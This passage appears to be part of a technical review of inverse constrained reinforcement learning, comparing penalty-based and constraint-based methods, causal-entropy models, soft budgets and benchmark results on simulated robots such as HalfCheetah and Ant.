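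The second half of the theorem states that solving the inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the ICRL problem. It assumes that rewards and costs are all weighted sums of the same features, with weights of either sign, so the class of costs includes the reward itself. Choosing c = r leaves a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so this cost solves both problems without revealing anything about the constraint. The equivalence doesn't exclude such solutions, although an entropy bonus or a ban on negative costs can rule out this one on the bridges, where each step has a reward of −1.

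Hugessen and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee by Kim and colleagues no longer applies, because it requires a bounded class and a class that contains every multiple of a cost is unbounded. They argue that methods with deep networks usually fall outside that guarantee anyway.

### Making the penalty work in practice

Their basic version, IRL-Base, clips a linear output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards using a running mean and variance. Clipping breaks the scaling condition again, but with rescaled rewards a penalty above 20 per step should rarely be necessary. A clipped output also has no gradient outside its range, which can stop learning. The full version, IRL-Plus, replaces the clipping and adds two further changes:

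- **A penalty on the expert's cost.** The output is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The loss includes 0.1 times the average squared cost of the expert's steps, which should be zero because the expert is safe. Costs elsewhere can grow freely.
- **Separate critics.** Reward and cost each have their own value network, or critic, as in PPO-Lagrangian.
- **Resets.** Training periodically reinitializes the last layer of the cost critic, because networks trained on early data can become slow to adapt. The reward critic keeps its weights, since the reward doesn't change.

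The cost network minimizes the expert's average cost minus the policy's, plus the squared term. (The paper's printed formula reverses the sign of the first part, which would raise the expert's cost, but its pseudocode is correct.)

If the network could set each cost independently, the cost of a pair that the expert visits would settle at

c = (ρ_policy − ρ_expert) / (0.2 ρ_expert).

If a pair makes up 10% of the expert's steps and 11% of the policy's, its cost would settle at 0.5. If the policy's share were 40% instead, the cost would settle at 15. The squared term therefore limits the cost of safe pairs, but that cost stays above zero while the policy visits them more often than the expert does. If the expert never visits a pair, nothing limits its cost, which can keep rising until the policy avoids the pair.

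### Results on five control tasks

Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on the five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. Most of the constraints limit the robot's horizontal position. They ran each method with five random seeds. They trained their own versions for 5 million steps per run, updating the cost network every 5,000 steps. They tuned only the cost network's learning rate for each task, choosing either 0.001 or 0.0001.

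Hugessen and colleagues used the last 50 test episodes of each run to measure the reward collected before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. They combined results across the five tasks using the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of the runs, and the average shortfall from a target score, each with a 95% confidence interval.

| Comparison | Reward before violation | Share of episodes with a violation |
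|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against maximum entropy ICRL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on 3 of 4 statistics |
| IRL-Plus against maximum entropy ICRL | Significantly higher on all 4 | Significantly lower on 3 of 4 |
| IRL-Base against GAIL-Constraint | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| IRL-Plus against GAIL-Constraint | Significantly higher except on the median | Significantly lower on most |

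The penalty on the expert's cost produced most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus. Separate critics and resets did not help individually, but together they helped slightly.

The results for individual tasks are weaker. In three of the five tasks, at least one penalty version collected more reward than ICRL at a similar violation rate, and the confidence intervals for reward did not overlap. In the other two, the intervals overlapped on both measures. Testing five penalty versions raised the chance that one would beat ICRL by luck.

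Another experiment trained the methods on HalfCheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. GAIL-Constraint collected no reward before its first violation. IRL-Plus and ICRL both kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus collected more reward than ICRL in all three cases, although the difference was significant only at 20%. A penalty method can therefore tolerate demonstrations that break the constraint, and GAIL-Constraint probably failed more because of its classifier or its training than because it lacks a multiplier.

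These results do not isolate the effect of removing λ, because the new versions also train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, while the ICRL baseline uses PPO. Hugessen and colleagues tried ICRL with SAC, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked well across the tasks. This suggests that λ is difficult to tune, which supports their argument for removing it. But we still don't know how well properly tuned ICRL with SAC would do, and they do not claim that inverse reinforcement learning is better in every case.

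### The two-path example

All these tests used the reward and environment in which the method learned the penalty. Liu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with a different reward or environment. The shortest path earns 10 but passes through a forbidden state. The second-shortest path earns 9 and avoids that state, and the expert always takes it.

A constraint method learns that the state is forbidden. A penalty method can explain the same behavior by subtracting 1 + η from the reward at that state, for any η above zero. The shortest path then earns 9 − η, so the agent takes the second path.

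In a new environment, the shortest path, which is forbidden, still earns 10, but the second path earns only 9 − 2η. The penalty reduces the forbidden path's return to 9 − η, which is still higher than 9 − 2η, so the penalized agent takes it. The constrained agent still avoids it. The table uses η = 0.5, which makes the penalty 1.5.

| Environment | Forbidden path, after penalty | Other path | Penalized agent takes | Constrained agent takes |
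|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 | 9 | Other path | Other path |
| New | 8.5 | 8 | Forbidden path | Other path |

A penalty works only if it is larger than the reward gained by breaking the rule. The demonstrations imply that the penalty must exceed 1, but not that it must be large enough for a future task. Maximum entropy training raises it somewhat further. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1.5, the policy would still take the forbidden path 38% of the time, so training keeps increasing the penalty. But the increases shrink as visits to that path become rare, and any finite penalty can be too small for some new reward.

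Hugessen and colleagues answer that the learned penalty can instead serve as the cost in a new constrained problem, with a new λ, because it should match the cost learned by ICRL up to a constant factor. In the example, any λ above 2/1.5 = 1.33 returns the agent to the safe path. Anwar and colleagues also solved a new constrained problem when they transferred their network to other robots.

It seems we can recover a hard constraint from the learned reward r − λ*c without knowing the best multiplier λ*, though Liu and colleagues object that recovering c requires λ* and that finding λ* amounts to solving the original constrained problem. The reward r is known, so subtracting the learned reward from it gives λ*c, which is zero for allowed pairs and positive for forbidden ones, whatever the value of λ*. For a soft constraint, we can use the expert's average total of λ*c as the new budget, so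 we don't need λ* separately there either.

A trained network rarely assigns exactly zero to a safe state-action pair. Using its output as a hard constraint therefore requires a threshold or a small positive budget, and setting either too low could forbid safe behavior.

### Sample complexity of the two approaches

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches mathematically in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the penalty method inverse reward correction. A correction Δr is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for r + Δr, by analogy with the feasible costs of Yue, Li and Liu. They compare how many samples it takes to estimate the whole set of feasible corrections with how many it takes to estimate the whole set of feasible costs.

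Their bounds apply to S states and A actions, both finite. The learner can query any state-action pair and receive a next state and an expert action, even in states the expert would never reach. It queries all pairs equally often until the estimated set is within ε of the true one, with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are at most

correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

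constraint: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

where R is the largest reward, and σ grows with the largest cost and with R divided by the smallest non-zero reward advantage.

The bound for constraints has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. If the largest reward and cost are both 1 and the smallest non-zero advantage is 0.1, the constant σ²/4 adds another factor of about 1,200 at γ = 0.99. Yue and colleagues say the extra samples are needed to estimate the reward advantage, which determines whether an action the expert avoids needs a cost.

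Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a constraint must take more samples. A better analysis or sampling strategy could narrow the gap between them. Also, ε is an error in rewards in one formula and in costs in the other, so the same ε need not mean equally good policies.

### Safety in a new environment

To compare safety, Yue and colleagues consider state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old and the new environment, and assume at least one exists. They prove that if the estimation error is small enough, a feasible cost learned in the old environment prevents the agent from taking any of these pairs in the new one under a hard constraint. Each pair has a positive cost, and the hard constraint's zero budget forbids any positive cost regardless of the reward.

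This does not cover rules that the old reward gave the expert no reason to break, such as one against the 12-step crossing.

For reward corrections, they give conditions under which the new policy becomes unsafe. The correction must make the expert's action best in the old environment, and the change of environment must then raise the value of a forbidden action above that of every allowed one. Their example is a grid of ten cells with a discount factor of 0.7, a goal worth 10, and a forbidden cell on the direct route to the goal. A correction of −3 at that cell gives the forbidden action a value of 1.9 and the detour a value of 2.401, so the agent takes the detour.

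In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are random. The forbidden action is worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The higher reward alone would cause this, since without the random moves the detour would be worth 4.802, still less than 6.8. Doubling the reward doubles the loss from taking the detour, from about 2.5 to 5.0, while the penalty for entering the forbidden cell stays at 3.

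Soft constraints weaken the guarantee, because a learned cost that works in one environment can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose entering a forbidden cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, without discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 correctly rules out a route that always enters the cell. If the same route enters the cell only 90% of the time in a new environment, its expected learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, even though its expected true cost of 0.9 is still over it. Changing only the reward leaves a policy's cost the same.

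The experiments used four seven-by-seven grids and three random seeds. In the new environments, the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%, and the goal's reward rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. Reward correction learned faster in the original grids, but its policies entered forbidden cells in the new ones. The policies with learned costs became safe and earned about as much as the expert. In a separate test with a soft constraint, where only the reward changed, reward correction remained safe up to a goal reward of 1.4 and failed at 1.6.

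Raising the goal's reward is a particularly hard test for a fixed penalty. But multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best under a hard constraint, so we could divide the new rewards by 15 before adding the correction. This would probably prevent most of the failures on these grids. It would not help in the two-path example, where only one path's reward changes.

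On HalfCheetah, Yue and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. Learning was again faster with the correction, but the correction failed to prevent violations in the new environment, while the learned cost transferred better. They used IRL-Base for the correction rather than the stronger IRL-Plus.

Their comparison changes how the method learns and how it applies the result at once. It does not test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal to learn a penalty and then apply it as a constraint with a new λ. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) similarly splits the learned reward into a task part and a remainder that penalizes violations, then uses the remainder as a constraint on new tasks. However, it also infers the task reward, so it doesn't test the proposal for a known reward.

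## Stochastic dynamics and soft constraints

The likelihood used to train the feasibility network assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the expert never violates the constraint. Neither assumption holds on a real road, where other drivers are unpredictable and even a careful driver sometimes ends up too close to the car ahead. One remedy is to use a model of the expert that accounts for random outcomes. Another is to allow the expert some violation of the constraint.

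### Choosing the action and choosing the luck

The obvious extension of the maximum entropy model to random transitions, which multiplies exp(β r(τ)) by the probability of every transition in τ, can go wrong. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent can take either a long path that always reaches a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The table uses β = 1 and no discounting.

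| Trajectory | Reward | Trajectory model | Expert who can't choose the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 | 0.667 | almost 1 |
| Shortcut, good outcome | 1 | 0.333 | about 10⁻²² |
| Shortcut, bad outcome | −100 | almost 0 | about 10⁻²² |

No policy can produce the probabilities in the third column, because the shortcut fails half the time and its good and bad outcomes must therefore be equally common. The model instead treats the two outcomes as separate options, as if the expert could pick the good one by giving up log 2, or about 0.69, points of reward. If the discount factor is below about 0.31, the long path's later reward counts for so little that the model makes the shortcut more likely than the long path.

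This can produce a false constraint. Suppose nothing is forbidden and ten demonstrations all take the long path, as any sensible expert would. According to the model, an unconstrained expert would take the shortcut a third of the time, so forbidding it makes the demonstrations 58 times as likely. We would infer that the shortcut is forbidden when the expert was only avoiding a bad gamble.

### Causal entropy

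The causal entropy of a policy measures only the randomness in its choice of actions, given the state in which it makes each choice:

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the transitions. Maximizing it favors actions with unpredictable results, an effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but one leads to a fixed state and the other to either of two states with equal probability. An agent that maximizes reward plus trajectory entropy takes the second action twice as often as the first. If it maximizes reward plus causal entropy instead, it takes both equally often. In a deterministic environment, the transitions have no entropy, so the two entropies are equal.

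The value calculation changes in one place. The average over possible next states replaces the value of the single next state:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]).

For the shortcut this average is −49.5, compared with 1 for the long path, which gives the last column of the table. When we multiply the action probabilities along a trajectory, the intermediate values no longer cancel. With β = 1 and no discounting, the logarithm of the product is

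r(τ) − V(s₀) − Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]).

The last sum measures the expert's luck, or how much better the states it reached were than expected. Subtracting it removes the trajectory model's credit for good outcomes. Over many demonstrations the luck averages out, and the likelihood gradient is again the expert's average minus the policy's. With few demonstrations, a run of good or bad outcomes can distort the gradient.

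Random transitions affect the algorithm of Anwar and colleagues less than they affect its derivation, because PPO trains the policy in a simulator, where it must act before the outcome is known, and PPO's optional entropy bonus applies only to the choice of actions. But the importance weights rely on the cancellation, so their formula is incorrect when transitions are random.

McPherson and colleagues apply causal entropy to environments with finitely many states. They also replace the outright ban on a state with a chance constraint, which allows an action if its probability of leading to that state is below a tolerance. The method estimates the tolerance from the demonstrations. The constraint limits the risk of each action but not of a whole run. With a tolerance of 5%, an agent that takes 20 actions at that level of risk enters the forbidden state at least once in 64% of runs.

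### A one-sided match with the expert

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use causal entropy in continuous environments. They replace the likelihood with a comparison of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes for each state-action pair. If Fᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of feature i under policy π, the objective is

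maximize J(π) + (1/β) H(π)  subject to  Fᵢ(π) ≤ Fᵢ(π_expert) for every i.

The policy may have at most as much of each feature as the expert. (The paper prints this inequality backwards, but its update rules enforce the version given here.) Each feature fᵢ has its own multiplier λᵢ, and the learned cost is the weighted sum Σ λᵢ fᵢ(s, a).

Training has these steps:

1. Train a policy on the reward alone.
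2. Pre-train the feature network as an autoencoder, which learns to compress state-action pairs from the policy and the expert into features and then reconstruct them.
3. Retrain the policy with PPO on the reward minus the learned cost, plus the entropy bonus.
4. Raise λᵢ if the policy has more of feature i than the expert, and lower it, to zero at most, if the policy has less.
5. Adjust the network to raise the features on the policy's trajectories and lower them on the expert's, weighting each feature by its λᵢ. Then return to step 3.

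This is close to the game by Kim and colleagues, in which the expert's cost is the policy's budget, but it uses up to 64 features at once. Baert and colleagues prove convergence for finite environments with fixed features, but not for a feature network that changes during training.

The first test is a grid where the agent must reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. With a certain probability, the agent moves to a random neighboring cell instead of taking its chosen action. As this probability rose, the new method's reward fell slightly and its constraint violations rose slightly. The maximum entropy method and its variational version failed when the probability was high. GAIL-Constraint earned the most reward but did not learn to respect the constraint.

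The method was tested on five simulated robots. It did about as well as the other methods on Ant, and had higher reward and fewer violations on HalfCheetah, Walker and Inverted Pendulum. On Swimmer it had the fewest violations, but GAIL-Constraint earned more reward. It did much better than the other methods on a highway task built from recorded German traffic, with a limit on either speed or distance to other cars. No method reached zero violations there, because in some scenarios the car already breaks the constraint at the start.

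These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but not for causal entropy in particular. The robots' dynamics are deterministic, which makes causal and trajectory entropy identical, so something else must explain the improvement. Pre-training is one possible explanation. Without it, the violation rate on Swimmer rose from 0.002 to 0.22 and the reward fell from 257 to 165.

On the grid, the entropy weight was only 0.00001, so the choice of entropy can hardly have affected the new policy. A likelier explanation is that random moves sometimes push even the expert into forbidden cells. Baert and colleagues limit the policy's cost to the expert's average, which already includes these accidents. The maximum entropy method is designed to bring the cost near zero, which may be impossible on such a grid.

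### What a positive budget changes

Under a soft constraint, a visit by the expert no longer proves that a state-action pair is allowed. If the expert may cross the lion's bridge in one run out of ten, about one recording in ten will show a crossing. A single such recording would make Scobee and Sastry's search discard the correct constraint.

We now infer the constraint from how often the expert does something. In the two-bridge example, this expert earns −9.6 on average, while always using the lower bridge would earn −6. An expert who gives up 3.6 points but still crosses occasionally must be limiting its use of the bridge. The cost we infer from this behavior depends on the budget. It is 1 per crossing with a budget of 0.1, and 0.5 with a budget of 0.05.

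*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, by Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, therefore fixes the budget in advance and learns only the cost. This loses no generality as long as the cost can scale with the budget, but the network's sigmoid output can't exceed 1. If we set the budget to 0.2 in the example, each crossing must have a total cost of 2, which the network has to spread over at least two of the bridge's steps.

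### Alternating between training and constraint adjustment

In theory, the method of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between two problems. The first finds the highest-reward policy whose cost is within the budget α, and adds it to a set of past policies. The second chooses the cost function that maximizes the lowest cost among the policies in this set, while keeping the expert's cost within the budget. Eventually, every past policy that earned more reward than the expert should exceed the budget.

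They prove that this converges to the expert's policy if rewards are non-negative, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's total cost equals the budget, which amounts to forbidding policies from earning more than the expert. The theorem therefore guarantees the expert's behavior, but the learned constraint may be unrelated to the true one.

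The practical version replaces the cheapest policy with a weighted mixture of all past policies, which is easier to optimize but loses the guarantee. Before training starts, the method fits a normalizing flow to the expert's state-action pairs. This is a neural network that estimates how densely the expert's data covers any given point. Each round then works as follows:

1. Train a new policy under the current cost. Whenever its cost exceeds the budget, gradient steps first bring the cost down, and then PPO improves the reward.
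2. Use the flow to find the share of the new policy's steps that are unlike the expert's. A step counts as unlike if its negative log-density is more than one standard deviation above the expert's average.
3. Sample trajectories from all the policies so far, drawing more from those with a larger share of unlike steps. Weight each trajectory by its own share.
4. Update the cost network to minimize

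−Jᶜ(mixture) + 15 max(0, Jᶜ(π_expert) − α).

The reweighting reduces conflicting updates in step 4 on pairs that both the policies and the expert visit. It helped only slightly in tests on small tasks. The mixture seems to matter more, since the version with neither the mixture nor the reweighting tended to diverge or cycle on one grid.

We can see what the budget does in step 4 by solving the problem exactly for three steps, ignoring the reweighting. The best solution assigns cost first where the ratio of past policies' visits to expert visits is highest, then moves to lower ratios until the expert's budget runs out.

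| Step | Expert's visits per run | Past policies' visits per run | Cost if α = 0.05 | Cost if α = 0.1 | Cost if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe side path | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lion's bridge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe main road | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Suppose the true cost is 1 on the lion's bridge and zero elsewhere, with a true budget of 0.1. The method learns the correct costs for the bridge and the main road only if it is given the correct budget. If the budget is too high, the method can penalize safe steps that the expert often takes. Whatever the budget, it assigns the full cost to the side path because the expert never goes there, so soft constraints don't prevent over-conservative solutions.

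The same example shows why the penalty weight must be large. While the expert is over budget, the cost of the lion's bridge falls only if the weight is above 0.9/0.1 = 9. Gaurav and colleagues found that 1.5 was too low and used 15.

They raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on two grids, and more cells received a high cost, as in the table. They had chosen 0.99 to rule out any cell with a cost of 1, but the budget applies to the average over runs. A policy could enter one such cell in 99 runs out of 100 and still meet the budget.

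### Results on HalfCheetah and Ant

On both robots, the constraint forbids positions below −1. This limit is harder than the −3 that Anwar and colleagues used because it is closer to where the robot starts. The cost network receives only the robot's position, so it has to learn a function of one variable. Each robot had 50 expert trajectories, and the policies were trained with PPO-Lagrangian. The table shows averages over five seeds. Constraint error is the mean squared error over positions from −5 to 5, and behavior distance measures how far the policy's positions are from the expert's.

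| Method | Constraint error, Ant | Constraint error, HalfCheetah | Behavior distance, Ant | Behavior distance, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL-Constraint | 0.17 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| Maximum entropy ICRL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Soft-constraint method | 0.07 | 0.05 | 6.8 | 10.2 |

The soft-constraint method recovered the constraint far more accurately. If the learned costs were all 0 or 1, its errors would amount to mislabeling 0.5 to 0.7 units of positions out of 10. A network that allowed everything would have an error of 0.40, so ICRL learned nothing useful on Ant. On HalfCheetah, ICRL came closer to the expert's behavior despite its much worse constraint, but the behavior distances vary so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

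The comparison favors the soft-constraint method, which used a budget of 5 for Ant and 15 for HalfCheetah, while ICRL used a budget of zero. The expert data only had to satisfy the larger budgets. These are looser than they seem because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a HalfCheetah can enter the forbidden region at step 189, stay there for the rest of its 1,000 steps, and still have a discounted cost just under 15.

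The method also worked on a grid where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. The constraint error was 0.08 without slipping, 0.02 when the agent slipped 10% of the time, and 0.08 again at 50%. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that a little slipping helps because the agent visits more states, while too much makes the demonstrations noisy.

On recorded highway traffic, the learned minimum center-to-center distance to the car in front rose from 60–80 meters at 72 km/h to 125–150 meters at 144 km/h. At both speeds, this is a gap of roughly three to four seconds, which is plausible, but the error can't be calculated because the true constraint is unknown.

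### What each method must be told

All these methods take the reward as given, and they differ most in how they set the limit on cost.

| Method | Dynamics | Limit on cost | Other choices made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Simulator, assumed deterministic | Near zero | Entropy weight, size penalty |
| McPherson and colleagues | All transition probabilities | Risk tolerance, estimated from the data | List of candidate constraints |
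| Baert and colleagues | Simulator | The expert's own average | Entropy weight, number of features |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Simulator | A fixed number | Penalty weight, threshold for unlike steps |

Gaurav and colleagues chose the budget for the robot experiments by trying 5 and 15. The expert data came from a known constraint, so the results could be checked against it. Recordings of human drivers come with no known constraint, and the demonstrations can't determine the budget either. In the three-step example, every budget gives a cost function that keeps the expert within the limit and puts the past policies over it.

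Using the expert's own average avoids guessing, but the estimate can be poor when there are few recordings. If the expert crosses the lion's bridge in one run out of ten, ten recordings have a 35% chance of containing no crossing. The method would then treat a risk the expert sometimes takes as completely forbidden.

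## Results on simulated robot locomotion

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on a small grid and two simulated robots and found that the policies it trained did about as well as the expert. A 2023 benchmark repeated the robot tasks with different settings and got worse results. In 2025 and 2026, several studies used the method as a baseline for newer ones.

### The tasks of 2021

HalfCheetah and Ant are simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard environments. HalfCheetah has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, and Ant has 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. In Gym, both robots earn reward for moving forward. Anwar and colleagues changed the rewards to count movement in either direction. HalfCheetah earns reward for the distance it covers in each step, and Ant for the distance it moves away from the origin.

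Both robots move backward more easily than forward, so an agent trained on the reward alone tends to run backward. The true constraint forbids every position with x < −3. Only the expert is given this constraint, and the simulator does not stop a robot from crossing the boundary. The test needs the changed reward because under the original one an agent would gain nothing by approaching the boundary, so staying away from it would not be evidence of a constraint.

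The third task, LapGridWorld, tests for reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. An agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid and gets 3 points whenever it moves onto a dollar-sign tile. The designer wants it to drive clockwise laps. But an agent that keeps stepping off a dollar-sign tile and back on earns 3 points every second step, or about 300 points in a run of 200 steps. Laps would earn that much only if every second tile had a dollar sign.

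The expert drives laps and gives up this extra reward, so the method should infer that something about the shortcut is forbidden. Forbidding anticlockwise steps is enough to prevent the shortcut. The state is only the tile number, so the network scores at most 242 tile-action pairs. A single lap shows the right action on every tile of the track. This makes LapGridWorld by far the easiest of the three tasks, but it shows that a demonstration can correct a badly chosen reward even when nothing in the environment is dangerous.

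| Task | Steps per run | Expert runs | Expert steps in total | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LapGridWorld | 200 | 1 | 200 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Ant | 500 | 45 | 22,500 | 10 |

### What the 2021 curves show

Anwar and colleagues plotted the true reward, which stops accumulating at the first violation, and the average number of violations per step in the nominal environment. Each plot also includes the expert and an agent trained without constraints.

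ICRL and GAIL-Constraint, the baseline that adds the logarithm of a classifier's output to the reward, reached the expert's level on both measures. The binary classifier with a Lagrange multiplier did much worse. The constraint likelihood was therefore no better than an adversarial classifier on these tasks. Anwar and colleagues base their case for the constraint likelihood on the transfer tests, where GAIL-Constraint failed.

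The results are plotted as curves with a band of one standard error. With ten seeds, that band is about a third as wide as the standard deviation between runs, so a few bad runs can be hard to see.

### The 2023 benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares four methods on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Three of the robots have a wall behind them, at position −3. Swimmer, a chain of three segments, moves forward more easily than backward, so its wall is in front. The fifth task is to balance a pole on a cart. The reward is higher on the left, where the wall is.

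| Task | State and action dimensions | Steps per run | Allowed positions | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18, 6 | 1,000 | x ≥ −3 | Distance covered |
| Ant | 113, 8 | 500 | x ≥ −3 | Distance from the origin, staying balanced |
| Biased Pendulum | 4, 1 | 100 | x ≥ −0.015 | Balancing, with more reward further left |
| Walker | 18, 6 | 500 | x ≥ −3 | Distance covered |
| Swimmer | 10, 2 | 500 | x ≤ 0.5 | Distance covered |

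The experts are agents trained by PPO-Lagrangian with the true constraint. They sometimes cross the wall, so the benchmark discards any run with a violation. The remaining demonstrations are all safe but may not be optimal, and in some easier environments the learned policies outperformed the experts. Suboptimal demonstrations weaken the inference, which assumes an optimal expert.

The next table shows the average reward collected before the first violation, followed by the share of runs with at least one violation. Anwar and colleagues' method appears in the benchmark as MECL, for maximum entropy constraint learning.

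| Task | GAIL-Constraint | Binary classifier | MECL | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 / 100% | 5.73 / 58% | 1.02 / 73% | 6.64 / 39% |
| Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
| Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |

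Agents trained with MECL never crossed the wall on Ant but crossed it in 40% of HalfCheetah runs and 88% of Swimmer runs. The variational method, introduced with the benchmark, did best overall, although MECL earned more reward on Walker and GAIL-Constraint was better on Swimmer.

A method can avoid all violations and still perform poorly. On Ant, MECL earned 37% less than the variational method, so its learned constraint may have been too strict, or its policy may have walked less well. A Walker run ends when the robot loses its balance, so a robot that falls early can't reach the wall three units behind it. Early falls may explain why GAIL-Constraint scored 28 points with no violations on Walker.

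The ranking of the methods also differs from the 2021 results. The binary classifier was clearly the worst method then, but this time it earned more reward than MECL on Ant, with the same violation rate.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the gap comes from how violations are measured. If a HalfCheetah policy crosses the wall for a single step in 40% of its runs, its violation rate is 40% on the benchmark but only 0.0004 violations per step on the 2021 measure, which is too small to see on a plot. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 true reward also stops accumulating at the first violation, so a policy that often crossed early in a run would have earned visibly less than the expert.

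The benchmark gives MECL's violation rate on HalfCheetah as 0.40 ± 0.24 and describes the second number as a standard deviation. But 0.24 is exactly 0.4 × 0.6, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that happens 40% of the time. For every other violation rate on the five robots, the same formula gives a value within 0.03 of the number after the ±, so those numbers are probably variances. The standard deviation for MECL on HalfCheetah would then be about 0.49.

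The benchmark compares MECL and the variational method over 100 runs of each trained policy, using a signed-rank test, which compares paired results. For HalfCheetah, it reports an average p-value of 1.52 × 10⁻²³, exactly the value the test gives when one method crosses the wall in all 100 runs and the other in none. Since MECL's overall crossing rate is 40% over five seeds, the most likely explanation is that two of its five training runs produced policies that always crossed, while the other three produced policies that never did.

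If so, 40% is the share of training runs that failed, and we can infer little from it about how risky a typical trained policy is. Two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 5% and 85%. Even if none of the ten HalfCheetah runs in 2021 failed, both studies could have the same underlying failure rate. With two failures among the fifteen runs, there would be a 10% chance that both occurred in the benchmark.

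The p-values show that one set of trained policies differs from another, but training again could produce different policies, so they don't establish which method is better either. A two-sided signed-rank test on the five seeds themselves can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

The training set-ups also differed. Anwar and colleagues tuned their settings by search and chose different ones for different robots. Their constraint network for HalfCheetah had 521 parameters. In the benchmark, every method used the same architecture on all five robots, with three hidden layers of 64 units for the policy, value and cost networks. A constraint network of that size has about 10,000 parameters, so it can fit the demonstrations more closely and rule out more of the space between them. The benchmark's learning rates came from Anwar and colleagues, who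 had used them with the smaller network.

Using the same architecture for every method makes a comparison fairer, but it can put a method that is sensitive to its settings at a disadvantage. The 2021 figures, however, come from researchers tuning their own method. Neither study measures how well MECL would do on the benchmark with equally careful tuning for each task.

### Demonstrations that break the constraint

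The benchmark also tests learning from an expert that sometimes crosses the wall. The expert takes random actions during some recordings, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contain a violation.

On HalfCheetah, violations rose and rewards fell as the share of bad trajectories increased. GAIL-Constraint and the binary classifier degraded most. MECL was the most robust of the four methods, but its performance dropped significantly when 80% of the trajectories were bad. In the later experiment by Hugessen and colleagues, ICRL's violations stayed near zero even at that level.

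This robustness is possible because the network never represents a hard constraint exactly, and its gradient depends on how often the expert and the policy visit a region. With an exact hard constraint, a single violation would make the likelihood of the correct constraint zero. Suppose a violating trajectory spends 50 of its 1,000 steps behind the wall. If 20% of the trajectories are like this, 1% of the expert's steps are forbidden, and if 80% are, the share is 4%. A policy that runs backward spends most of its time behind the wall, so the gradient keeps lowering the scores there until the policy's share is close to the expert's. The percentage of violating trajectories may therefore make the test look harsher than it is. Reporting the percentage of violating steps as well would describe the data more fairly.

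### Noise in the simulator

Another benchmark test adds normally distributed noise to every transition, with mean 0 and a scale of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods generally coped until the noise reached a certain scale, such as 0.1 on HalfCheetah. Moderate noise even helped MECL and the binary classifier, which the benchmark paper attributes to noise producing stricter constraints and therefore fewer violations. Similarly, a little slipping improved the learned constraint in Gaurav and colleagues' gridworld experiment.

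Accumulated noise may explain the failure at 0.1. If the scale is a standard deviation and the noise acts on the robot's position, it adds up over a run like a random walk. After 1,000 steps, the three noise levels would typically displace the robot by 0.03, 0.3 and 3.2 units. At the highest level, a robot trying to stand still at the origin would drift past the wall in about a third of its runs. Violations would then often result from the noise, whatever constraint the network had learned.

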